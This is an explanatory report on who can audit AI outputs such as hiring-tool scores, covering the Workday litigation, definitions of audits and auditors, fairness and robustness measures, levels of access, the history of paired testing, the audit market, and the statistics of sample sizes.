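# Who Can Audit AI Outputs, and What Access and Expertise It Takes

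## What an audit of AI outputs is

An audit of AI outputs is a systematic check of an AI system's outputs against a stated standard, ending in a reported judgement. The output may be a score, a ranking, a written answer or, where the system works as an agent, an action on a computer. The standard may come from a law, the developer's promises or the auditor. It might require that the system treat men and women alike, or that its answers stay consistent when someone rewords the question.

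For example, the American company Workday sells employers a recruiting platform with a feature for screening applicants, called Candidate Skills Match. According to Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, the feature checks how far a CV covers the skills a job requires and shows the employer a label of "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening features and was rejected every time. He and other applicants are suing Workday for discrimination by age, race, sex and disability. As of mid-November 2026, the court had not decided whether the tools discriminate.

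The applicant is in the worst position to check the label, because it goes to the employer and the applicant receives only an interview or a rejection. In January 2026 Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued a different vendor, Eightfold AI, over this lack of access. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* alleges that the company scores applicants from 0 to 5 using information that is often inaccurate. According to Fortune (2026), they argue that applicants have a legal right to see and correct this information, much as borrowers do with a credit report. The law firm Fisher Phillips quotes Eightfold's response that it does "not scrape social media and the like".

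The employer sees much more: the label on each of its own applicants, the people it hired, and the features and criteria it switched on. It does not see other employers' applicants or how the model arrives at a label. An auditor hired by the employer starts with the same information. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, so employers do hire such auditors. A regulator starts with less. Larger American employers file a yearly form, the EEO-1, that counts their staff by race, sex and type of job. The form contains no scores, so a regulator that wants them has to ask for them.

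That leaves the developer, which can inspect the model, the code and its own tests, but cannot freely look at everything. In July 2026 the court found that the applicant data sit in separate, password-protected customer accounts, and that Workday's contracts bar it from freely accessing them. The plaintiffs also failed to get Workday's own bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the court treated the test data as privileged because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator either.

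### Audit and evaluation

An evaluation is a test that measures behaviour, such as running a thousand CVs through a screening tool and counting the labels. An audit uses such measurements as evidence for a judgement. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a test, which produces observations under particular conditions, from an audit, which must also judge whether the evidence is adequate for the stated purpose and specify the limits of that judgement.

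An audit therefore needs a standard, and laws often supply only part of one. For example, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of robustness for high-risk systems, but Owotogbe and colleagues point out that rules like this are not working specifications. Someone still has to decide what level is appropriate for a given tool before anyone can say whether it passed.

An audit also needs a scope that states what the auditor examined and when. In the Workday litigation, the court has separated what Workday's own AI does from screening on criteria that an employer chose, which it compared to an employer sorting applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet. An audit of the matching model alone could find no problem while the employer's settings shut out older applicants, and an audit of one employer's hiring could find a disparity that the model did not contribute to. The date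 matters in this case because Workday bought another screening company, HiredScore, in 2024, after the case had begun, and an audit of the earlier platform would not cover the features that came with it.

An audit ends with a reported judgement. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend that every audit report state its scope, conclusions, reasoning, recommendations and level of assurance, which grades how much the auditor verified directly and how much it took on the company's word. They also recommend that conclusions lapse when their assumptions no longer hold.

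People use the word "audit" much more loosely than this. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, take aviation as their model, where an audit has an independent external auditor, a traceable process tied to a standard, and evidence gathered at the same level as the fault (a fault in the whole aircraft calls for a test of the whole aircraft). They note that much of what passes for AI auditing lacks these conditions, especially independence. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, use a broader definition, which includes any empirical study that compares a system's performance with expected behaviour as part of a wider accountability process. The stricter definition would exclude every check that a developer runs on itself, and developers are often the only people in a position to run one. It seems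 better to count internal audits as well, and to ask who carried out each audit.

### Who the auditors are

Hartmann and colleagues classify auditors by their relationship to the system's developer. A first-party auditor is the developer itself, usually through an internal team. A second-party auditor is a contractor working for the developer, such as a large accounting firm or a specialist AI audit company. Hartmann and colleagues see a risk of "audit washing" in second-party audits, because the contractor has an incentive to please its client. Third-party auditors are independent of the developer and include academics, journalists, regulators, campaigning organisations, users and the people a system affects.

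Public audit offices, which examine how governments run their programmes, belong with the regulators, though the fit is imperfect. They are independent of private vendors, but Hartmann and colleagues doubt that a state body is fully independent when it inspects a system that the state operates.

Evaluation nonprofits such as METR, which tests the most advanced AI models, are harder to classify. They often need the developer's consent to do their work, and consent tends to come with a contract. Hartmann and colleagues rule out any contractual relationship between a third-party auditor and the developer, so by their definition a nonprofit that signs such a contract becomes a second-party auditor. Brundage and colleagues use "third-party" for auditors who work under exactly such agreements, and try to secure their independence through disclosure of financial ties, standard terms of engagement,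 and waiting periods for staff who move between auditor and industry. Their usage fits the practice better, provided that one looks at who controls the work. A nonprofit that chooses its own questions and publishes its own conclusions is a third party even if it signed a contract to get access, but if the developer sets the questions and can suppress the findings, the nonprofit is a contractor regardless of its legal form.

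Independence is more complicated in the hiring case because both Workday and the employer influence each decision. A consultancy that the employer pays to examine Workday's tool is independent of Workday but not of the employer, whose settings may be causing the problem.

Auditors also differ in training. A specialist auditor is a person or organization that audits professionally or has research training, inside or outside the company. A user auditor has no audit training and tests or reports on a system as someone who uses it or is affected by it. An applicant who sends the same CV under two names and compares the replies is a user auditor. A statistician at Workday who runs a similar comparison on ten thousand CVs is a first-party specialist auditor.

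### Unfair outputs

Owotogbe and colleagues define fairness as the extent to which a system avoids unjustified differences in outcomes between people or groups. The simplest measure of a difference is the fairness gap, the difference between two groups in the average decision or score they receive. Statisticians know it as the demographic parity difference. Where the decision is yes or no, the average is just the share of each group that the tool selects:

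$$\text{fairness gap} = \frac{\text{selected from group A}}{\text{applicants in group A}} - \frac{\text{selected from group B}}{\text{applicants in group B}}$$

If a tool selects 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 45 of 100 from group B, the gap is 15 percentage points. With only 100 people in each group, chance makes this figure imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 point to about 29. If the tool instead gives labels such as strong, good, fair and low, the auditor must first decide what to count, perhaps the share of each group that receives "strong".

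The gap is a measurement, and judging it requires a standard. The law firm Ogletree Deakins makes the same point about American employment law, where adverse-impact analysis, the comparison of outcomes across groups, is a statistical method and not a theory of discrimination. One familiar American standard is the four-fifths rule, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as a warning sign. In the example, 45% divided by 60% is 0.75, so the tool fails. If the rates had been 80% and 95%, the gap would still be 15 points, but the ratio would be 0.84 and the tool would pass. The rule may not last. It comes from decades-old federal hiring guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review.

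A gap also does not show what caused it. Suppose the job requires a licence, which 80 of the applicants in group A and 60 of those in group B hold, and the tool selects three-quarters of the licence holders in each group and nobody else. It again selects 60 applicants from group A and 45 from group B. Licence holders fared equally well in both groups, so the whole gap comes from the licence requirement. Whether the job justifies that requirement cannot be determined from the outputs alone.

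### Robustness failures

A robustness failure is a breakdown of acceptable behaviour when inputs or operating conditions change. "The tool is robust" is too vague to check. According to Owotogbe and colleagues, a robustness claim has to name the system or component, the change in conditions, the behaviour that must hold despite the change, and an acceptance criterion that separates a pass from a fail. Their example is an image classifier that must keep a stated minimum accuracy when random noise of a stated severity is added to the test images.

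One claim about the hiring tool could be that Candidate Skills Match gives the same label in at least 98 cases out of 100 when applicants submit the same CV as a PDF instead of a Word file. The change of file format gives auditors something to test. The threshold, which is invented here, defines failure; without it, two auditors could reasonably disagree about whether a result of 95 meant the tool had failed.

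Robustness to one kind of change is no evidence of robustness to another. A classifier that handles noisy images may still misclassify foggy ones, and a hiring tool that reads PDFs correctly may misread a CV in two columns. Some changes are deliberate. An applicant might paste the job posting into a CV in white text, invisible to a human reader, hoping to be rated a better match. For attacks like this, the auditor needs a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker knows and can do. An applicant who can submit fifty versions and see how the labels change is a stronger attacker than one who has only read the posting.

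The failure may also lie outside the model. If the component that extracts text from the PDF scrambles the columns, the applicant may still come out as "low" even though the model works just as it did in testing. An audit that covered only the model would miss this.

The same test can reveal unfairness or a robustness failure. Suppose an auditor changes only the name on a CV and the tool's label changes. The auditor needs more than one pair of CVs to tell which problem the tool has. If labels rise and fall with no pattern, the tool is unstable. If they tend to fall when the name suggests a particular ethnic group, the tool is biased, which Owotogbe and colleagues use to mean a systematic tendency towards poorer outcomes for some people.

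### Four kinds of access

How much of this an auditor can check depends on access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sets out the usual terms for the types of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities behind an output. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and its activations, the intermediate values it computes for a given input. Outside-the-box access lets the auditor examine records about the system, such as training data, documentation, logs and internal test results, and talk to staff who can explain them.

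The terms black-box, grey-box and white-box describe how much of the model's inner workings an auditor can see. Outside-the-box access is separate, and an auditor can have plenty of it without being able to query the model. Auditors often have more than one kind of access. An employer that submits invented CVs to its own job posting and reads the labels has black-box access to the tool, and its settings and hiring records give it some outside-the-box access. Workday's privileged bias tests are outside-the-box evidence. The rejected applicant lacks even black-box access, having sent an input but never seen the label. Each kind of access lets an auditor find different problems, so Casper and colleagues hold that nobody can properly interpret an audit's result without knowing which kind the auditor had.

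## Why auditing was left to specialists

People with no prior research training did much of the work in the earliest discrimination audits. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces the method to the United States of the 1940s and 1950s, when civic groups joined with researchers to study race relations. Statutes did not yet protect civil rights, so the groups had to rely on persuasion, which required evidence. In a community self-survey, residents organised the study and conducted the interviews, with training and support from researchers. A 1951 manual for these surveys explained that "knowledge self-obtained seems more authentic than second-hand knowledge". Some groups then discussed the results with the organisations they had tested.

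### Paired testers and paper applicants

By the 1970s, audits had become a way to enforce civil rights law. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large audits of the housing market, which community groups and local researchers helped run. Paired testers, one Black and one white, matched in age, background and story and made the same enquiry about a home. If race was the only difference between the testers, any difference in treatment had to be due to race. Testers had to learn to follow a script but did not need to know statistics.

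Social scientists later moved away from this design, partly for good methodological reasons. Two people never differ only in race, and a tester who expects hostility may provoke it. Partnerships with community groups also took a lot of work and did little for an academic career, and by the 2000s many applications had moved online.

Researchers turned instead to the correspondence study, which replaces the tester with a fictitious application. In the best-known example, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements, sending each employer four CVs with systematically varied names. CVs with typically white names received 50% more callbacks than the others. A few researchers could run the whole study, so testers from the community no longer had a role.

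The new design was more rigorous but lost some advantages of the old one. Vecchione and colleagues point out that many later studies send the two kinds of application to different employers, which measures discrimination across a market without identifying which employers discriminate. Most also stop at the callback. In one analysis of over 100 hiring audits, only 13 looked at who received a job offer. And because the applicants are fictitious, no one can tell a journalist or a legislator what happened at the interview.

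### From landlords to platforms

In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed using the approach of housing audits on internet platforms. They saw that while a housing audit estimated discrimination among landlords in general, an audit of search would in practice be an audit of Google, which held as much as 98% of the search market in some countries. A company in that position was likely to resist being audited.

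Sandvig and colleagues also expected the work to need far more tests. Platforms personalise their results, so one person's searches reveal little about how the system treats everyone else, and they thought a small team of hired testers would produce too little data too slowly. Auditors would probably have to build separate software for each platform. Yet the design they rated most promising of the five they compared recruits large numbers of ordinary users through a crowdsourcing site. Anyone could run the tests, though researchers would choose them and analyse the results.

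One of the first well-known audits of this kind began when a user, the Harvard professor Latanya Sweeney, searched for her own name and saw an advertisement suggesting that she had an arrest record. The company behind the advertisement had no arrest record for her. After a handful of suspicious searches, she ran the larger study reported in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013). She compiled 63 first names, nearly all from earlier research on the names given to Black and white babies, matched them with the surnames of real people, and searched for 2,184 full names on two websites. Advertisements suggesting an arrest appeared in 81% to 95% of searches for names such as DeShawn and Jermaine, compared with 0% to 60% for names such as Jill and Emma.

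The searches could not show why this happened. The advertiser said it had given Google the same text for groups of surnames, regardless of first name, so Google's delivery system may have produced the pattern. Anyone could have made Sweeney's first discovery, but it took a researcher to show that it was not a coincidence.

Gender Shades (2018) tested commercial software that classifies people as male or female from a photograph. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, and Timnit Gebru needed only the access that any software developer could get. Assembling suitable photographs was harder. Some standard collections were about 77% male or 95% light-skinned, so Buolamwini and Gebru built one with a better balance of sex and skin type and had a dermatologist rate the skin types. Balakrishnan (2022), summarising a paper by Vecchione and colleagues, reports error rates of up to 34% for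 women of colour and 0.8% for white men.

The auditors sent their results to Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii about two months before naming them in public. All three released new versions within seven months of the original audit. A repeat of the test in August 2018 compared the gap in error rates between the groups that each system served best and worst:

| Company | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
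|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |

Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not named, misclassified 31% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women in the same follow-up. This suggests naming a company puts useful pressure on it. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the first audit did not test either company, and they may also have improved in the meantime.

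### Auditing becomes a business

By 2021 there were enough academic audits for a systematic review, *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021). Companies had also started to pay for audits. Two vendors of hiring tools commissioned outside reviews, pymetrics from academic researchers and HireVue from the consultancy ORCAA. When pymetrics advertised its study as a "third-party audit", researchers objected in an open letter because the company had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results of its review.

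The large accounting firms followed. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) describes the market in early 2024. Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, known as the Big Four, were all advertising frameworks or tools for "responsible" or "trustworthy" AI. Start-ups such as Holistic AI and Babl AI were raising money, and two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, had begun to test advanced models for dangerous abilities and deceptive behaviour. The Big Four had an obvious advantage because they had audited nearly every company in the S&P 500 in 2017. They also had long experience of turning legislation into business. Founders of two of the firms helped write a British railway law of 1868 that required the kind of accounting their firms specialised in, and the firms later became major railway auditors.

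In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock and colleagues made the first broad attempt to find out who was auditing AI. They listed 438 people at 189 organisations, interviewed leading figures in the field, and received 152 survey responses. Only 56 of the respondents had taken part in an audit. Of these, 12 had been first-party auditors, 16 second-party and 11 third-party, with some choosing more than one role or none. The sample came mostly from the United States and Europe. It also left out most community-run audits, because the researchers chose to focus on professionals. The survey is therefore good evidence of how professionals worked in 2022, but it cannot show how much auditing users were doing.

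Professional auditors were not working closely with the people their audits were meant to protect. Of 46 auditors who answered the question, 19 called it critical to involve those most at risk of harm, but only two could link to a documented method for doing so. Auditors also did not have much power over the companies. Four in five had recommended changes that the company never made.

For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues classified 390 tools available to auditors, from software to checklists, and held 27 interviews with 35 practitioners at companies, universities, nonprofits, newsrooms and government agencies. Nearly half of the tools helped people set or manage standards, and around 120 measured performance. Only about 45 helped auditors discover harms, about a dozen supported campaigns for change, and two helped communicate results. The search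 was in English and probably missed tools from elsewhere, but sampling is unlikely to explain such a large imbalance. Developers had built tools mainly for people who already knew which system to examine and what to measure.

More than three-quarters of the tools were free and open-source, so the price of software cannot have kept many people out of auditing.

### What keeps other people out

Companies grant most access beyond the public product by private contract, and they choose whom to sign with. They have no reason to negotiate with a rejected job applicant, who has nothing to offer them. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, report that pymetrics helped frame the questions its auditors asked, and that HireVue controlled the scope of its audit and the publicity around it. One auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that those who get in are usually "the people who are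 willing to say nice things". Even second-party auditors, who work under contract, did not always get enough access. In Costanza-Chock and colleagues' survey, 58% of them lacked data or technical access they needed, compared with 50% of third-party auditors and none of the first-party ones.

Confidentiality makes auditing hard to learn. Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process. Seven supplied some documentation and four supplied results, and several of the others said agreements with clients prevented them from sharing. Newcomers therefore had few finished audits to study. They also had no established procedure to follow, because only 7% of auditors used a standard framework and set of tools, and most built their own. This secrecy favours firms that have done audits before, regardless of the quality of those audits.

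Auditors without a contract have to collect their own data, which takes money and time. Interviewees told Ojewale and colleagues that Reddit and Twitter had started charging heavily for automated access after AI developers began copying the sites' contents to train models. A journalist described writing custom programs to collect data from web pages and then constantly repairing them. For a government auditor, 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns meant and how to combine them. A university or a newspaper can sometimes provide the money and staff time for this work, but a volunteer with a complaint usually cannot.

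The legal risks, which differ from country to country, also favour organisations with lawyers. When Sandvig and colleagues wrote their proposal, one of them had recently been advised that automatically collecting data from websites was almost certainly illegal under American computer-misuse law. Some lawyers advise companies against internal audits, because a company that has found discrimination can no longer say it was unaware of it. An interviewee in Ojewale and colleagues' study said that organisations sometimes hire an outside contractor as a second-party auditor because they are unsure what liability they would take on by doing the audit themselves.

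Statistical proof is a more basic difficulty, and it would remain even if every company cooperated. Suppose that employers call back 6% of applicants with one kind of name and 9% of those with another, a relative difference of 50%, as in the CV study. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor who compares two separate groups of applications needs roughly this many in each:

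$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two callback rates, and the answer is about 1,200. One applicant with two versions of a CV cannot come close to that number. The problem is worse for small groups. When asked about auditing outcomes for transgender and intersex people, Alex Vaughan of pymetrics told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that sample size was a real obstacle.

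The 2019 Apple Card dispute shows why a proper sample matters. The entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they had access to the same assets. Many others, including Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, described similar experiences. The complaints led New York's financial regulator to investigate, and it eventually cleared Apple of wrongdoing. People whose limits seemed fair had little reason to post about them, so the complaints could not show how common the problem was or whether sex explained it.

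Legislators have mostly given auditing roles to professionals rather than users. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, requires the largest ones to undergo a yearly audit by an independent organisation with "proven expertise" in risk management. It separately allows approved researchers to request data if they belong to a research organisation. The UK's Online Safety Act provides for reports by a "skilled person" whom the regulator, Ofcom, nominates or approves. The EU law encourages platforms to engage with affected groups when they assess their own risks, but it gives users no power to begin an audit, choose its questions or see its evidence. Hartmann and colleagues argue that European oversight also needs audits by researchers and civil society to fill this gap.

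### Difficulty and control

There are two possible explanations for why specialists came to dominate auditing. One is that the work is hard. Sandvig and colleagues give the example of Reddit, which had published most of the code that ranks its posts. Expert programmers read the same code and disagreed in public about what it did. That code was free for anyone to read, but it was still hard to interpret. Given this difficulty, the sample sizes, and the months of data cleaning, it is unsurprising that trained people do most audits.

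Terzis and colleagues stress control and money instead. They point out that the final version of the EU's audit rules added a sentence saying that the conflict-of-interest provisions should not exclude firms that already audit the company's finances. A Big Four firm can therefore judge a platform's algorithms while depending on the same client for accounting fees. The platform also proposes the benchmarks for its own audit, and an auditor with suggestions about them can still give a verdict of "positive with comments". Auditors may leave out questions they consider impossible to audit, as long as they explain why, and Terzis and colleagues fear that the hardest questions about social harm will go unexamined.

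Much of this was a prediction that Terzis and colleagues based on legal texts, consultation responses and the firms' own advertising. They did not measure the quality of completed audits. But evidence from other industries supports their concern about payment. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits, in which auditors reported more accurately when a central fund paid them than when the inspected firm did. There is less evidence that auditors themselves set out to restrict entry to the profession. Respondents to a survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues ranked formal accreditation of auditors near the bottom of 13 possible regulations.

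The paired-tester studies help separate the two explanations. They were demanding, and specialists had to design the comparison and analyse the results, but ordinary people did the testing and community groups helped decide what was worth testing. Statistical difficulty is a good reason to have a statistician on the team, but not to exclude everyone else. The example above needs about 2,400 applications, 1,200 in each group, and several hundred volunteers could supply them if someone coordinated the work.

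Professional skill also does not guarantee that an auditor will ask the right question. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had tested facial recognition systems for years and had the expertise to compare error rates between racial groups. According to Raji and colleagues, it did not make that comparison in its regular vendor tests until 2019, after Gender Shades had drawn wide attention to the issue.

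## What can be learned from outputs alone

Federal testers could have compared facial recognition errors between racial groups years earlier without examining the inner workings of any product, because they needed only photographs, the software's answers and a record of who was in each picture. An audit with black-box access works this way and takes six steps.

Suppose an employer lets an auditor submit invented CVs to a job posting and read the hiring tool's labels. The auditor first writes down a hypothesis, for example that the tool labels CVs with typically Black names "strong" or "good" as often as the same CVs with typically white names, to within two percentage points. Doing this before seeing any labels stops the auditor from later choosing the comparison that looks worst or best. Next, the auditor chooses the inputs (the jobs, CVs and names), then collects the outputs and records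 the date, the software version and the employer's settings.

The auditor then has to score the outputs. Written assessments of a candidate are harder to score than labels, so many auditors restrict what the model may answer. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, told each language model to act as a hiring manager and reply with one word, "yes" or "no", and excluded any reply that contained neither. This makes scoring reliable, but it also makes the test less like how employers use these models. If a model refused to answer more often for one group, excluding the refusals would hide that. The fifth step is to test whether chance could explain the difference between the groups, and the last is to report the result with its limits.

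### Collecting the outputs

Auditors can obtain outputs from a system they do not control in several ways. In a scraping audit, a program repeatedly requests pages from a website and saves the results. Sandvig and colleagues give the example of a journalist at The Atlantic who requested Netflix addresses one after another and found 76,897 film categories. Scraping can collect material that anyone can load, but it misses whatever the site shows only to logged-in users, and it would not reach the hiring tool's labels. Because scraping does not vary anything about the user, auditors also learn little about why the results look as they do.

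Many developers also sell access to a programming interface, or API, that lets software send inputs directly to a model. The auditor controls every word of the input and can collect tens of thousands of answers cheaply. However, this doesn't test the product built around the model, and the same model may behave differently once an employer or a hospital adds its own instructions and settings. A developer can also change the model behind an API without changing its name.

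These differences can be large. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) ran the same medical cases through 24 configurations of 17 models. Some configurations differed only in whether the model reasoned before answering, or in the numerical precision of its weights. Across configurations, the share of responses giving the high opioid dose to the same reference patient, a white man, ranged from 6% to 93%. The software and providers running the models also varied, so the settings alone may not explain this range. Still, an audit of one configuration is weak evidence about another.

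Auditors can study a personalised service by creating artificial accounts, or "sock puppets", run by programs. Two accounts can differ in a single trait, including traits that real people may not want to discuss, such as HIV status or poverty. But artificial accounts lack a real account's years of history, and platforms try to detect and block them. Sandvig and colleagues add that enough false accounts could disturb the system the auditor is trying to measure.

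Volunteers can supply what artificial accounts lack by sharing their own results through screenshots or a browser extension. Surveys are less reliable. Sandvig and colleagues note that in some other fields, people's answers about their own behaviour have been wrong as often as half the time. Even accurate records come only from people who choose to share them, which was also a weakness of the Apple Card complaints. A difference between two volunteers' results could also have many causes. An auditor can regain some control by asking all the volunteers to run the same search or to pose as someone else, but people are slower than programs and may want to be paid.

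### Changing only the name

The cleanest black-box test of unequal treatment is the paired-input test, which works like a correspondence study but tests software instead of an employer. The auditor submits the same case twice, changing only a marker of group membership, usually a name. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, proposed it as an auditing method because regulations required audits without specifying how to conduct them. They found moderate differences by race and gender, which mostly persisted when they changed the application materials or the wording of the task.

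Gao and colleagues ran the test on 14 models from eight developers. For each of 6,006 real job postings they built four pairs of applicants with identical education, work history, age and gender, and gave one a typically Black name and the other a typically white name. That made 24,024 pairs per model. Most pairs reveal nothing about a gap, because both applicants get the same answer. The analysis therefore depends on the pairs that split. If $b$ is the number in which only the white-named applicant gets a "yes" and $c$ the number in which only the Black-named applicant does, McNemar's test computes

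$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

For GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, $b$ was 953 and $c$ was 443, which gives a test statistic of about 186, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The fairness gap is $(953-443)/24{,}024$, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of white names. An earlier large field experiment on American employers found a gap of 1.6 points.

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Most favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, and most also favoured women. The newest model in the study came out in April 2026, so these results do not apply to models that employers may have adopted since. They show why an auditor should test for a gap in either direction.

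A name is an imperfect marker of a group because it may also suggest age or social class. With one name per group, the auditor cannot separate the effect of the group from the effect of that name. Young and Matthews therefore used two names for each combination of race and sex, and *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of CV summaries, used 40 first names for each of eight groups. The choice of marker also matters. Young and Matthews describe a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group changed the models' answers in only partly overlapping ways. In another study they cite, asking models to rank applicants instead of rating them shifted the results about as much as the applicants' names did.

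The test can also miss a gap between groups, even with better names. The earlier tool that selected only licence holders would show no gap in this test, because both CVs in a pair would list the licence or both would omit it, yet its gap among real applicants was 15 points. To find that gap, the auditor needs the tool's decisions on real applicants. According to *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), standard fairness software generally assumes data from a real population and does not directly support paired tests, so an auditor who wants both kinds of evidence has to do two separate analyses.

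### How many cases an audit needs

An auditor who compares two separate groups of applicants, instead of matched pairs, can use the same sample-size formula as for callbacks. Its constant comes from squaring 1.96 + 0.84, where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. If the tool selects 50% of one group and 40% of the other, the number needed in each group is

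$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,0.5(1-0.5)+0.4(1-0.4)\,]}{(0.5-0.4)^2} \approx 384$$ Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number.

| Selection rates | Cases per group | Total if the auditor chooses the inputs | Records to collect if the smaller group is 2% of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 384 | 768 | 19,200 |
| 50% and 45% | 1,560 | 3,120 | 78,000 |
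| 50% and 49% | 39,200 | 78,400 | 1,960,000 |

The last column is for an auditor who samples real records at random and wants the full number from the smaller group. If that group makes up 2% of applicants, finding 1,560 of its members takes about 78,000 records. This is more than necessary, because the larger group then contains far more people than the formula requires. Allowing for that surplus lowers the total to about 40,000, still nearly 13 times the 3,120 inputs needed by an auditor who can write them. Being able to choose the inputs can therefore matter more than having a large archive of outputs.

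Using pairs of matched CVs reduces the sample needed further when the name rarely changes the tool's decision. In Gao and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5-turbo, the model made different decisions on the two CVs in only 5.8% of pairs. At that rate, about 1,000 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 2.1 points. Comparing separate groups would take about 8,700 applicants in each group if the model selected around half of them. Matched CVs remove the noise that differences in applicants' qualifications add to a comparison of separate groups.

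### Subgroups and false alarms

Comparing outcomes by race and then by sex can miss unequal treatment in both comparisons. Suppose a tool screens equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and selects 40% of the Black women and white men but 60% of the Black men and white women. It selects half of each race and half of each sex, so neither comparison shows a gap, even though the selection rate for Black women is 20 percentage points lower than for Black men. To detect this, the auditor has to compare the intersecting subgroups directly.

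Testing combinations of traits quickly increases the amount of data needed. Four races and two sexes make eight subgroups, so at 1,560 cases each the auditor needs 12,480 inputs. In randomly sampled traffic, a group that makes up 2% of applicants might split into two subgroups of 1%, which would raise the number of records needed from 78,000 to 156,000.

More comparisons also mean more false alarms. At the 5% level, a single test of a fair tool has a one-in-twenty chance of showing a significant difference. An auditor who runs 20 independent tests on the same tool has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For the 14 models Gao and colleagues tested, the threshold fell to about 0.36%, and two models that had appeared to favour Black names, Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast, no longer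 showed a significant difference.

The stricter threshold makes real gaps harder to detect. With 14 tests, the example above requires about 2,800 cases per group instead of 1,560. A less strict method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the differences an auditor reports. Young and Matthews used it for 1,386 comparisons in the larger of their two studies. If the models had treated all patients alike, about 69 of those comparisons would have been significant at the 5% level by chance. After the correction, none of the 1,386 was significant.

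The way an auditor searches for a problem can also make it look larger than it is. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a model invented personas from different groups and had each choose between two everyday actions, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. They measured the fairness gap, which is the difference between the highest and lowest rates at which the groups chose an action. With six racial groups of 20 personas each, that gap would average about 28 percentage points by chance if every group had a true rate of 50%. The researchers therefore compared each gap with simulations in which all the groups had the same rate.

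Alexander and colleagues also rewrote a scenario up to three times if it showed no significant gap, and did not adjust the significance tests for the extra attempts. With four tries at the 5% level, a fair model has up to a 19% chance of failing at least one. Across the 804 combinations of activity and group type, this would produce at most about 150 false alarms. They kept 506 cases, so chance is unlikely to account for most of them, but it may account for a substantial minority. They say the collection does not estimate how common such gaps are.

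An auditor with black-box access can deal with this by treating the first round as a search for leads and testing each lead again on new inputs. Someone working from a fixed archive of past decisions may not have enough records left for a second round.

### Repeating and perturbing inputs

Robustness tests use the same access. The auditor changes something that should not matter, such as a CV's file format or an irrelevant fact in a question, and checks whether the output changes.

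Before changing an input, the auditor should submit it several times as it is. Language models often sample each next word at random, and their answers can vary even under settings meant to prevent this. Young and Matthews call the rate of such changes the noise floor. They cite a study in which a clinical AI agent changed its action in 8.7% of pairs of identical inputs. For decisions about caution with controlled substances, the figure was 17.9%. If a hiring tool changes its label for 9% of CVs when the name changes and for 9% when nothing changes, the name probably has no effect.

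Random switches inflate the share of answers that change, because they are counted even though the name didn't cause them. They affect the fairness gap less, because they should help each group about as often as they hurt it and so mostly cancel out. An auditor looking for unfairness should report the gap, and one looking for instability should report the share of changed answers alongside the noise floor.

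Often an auditor runs many trials and finds no failure. How much reassurance does that give? If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for a small $p$ gives approximately

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

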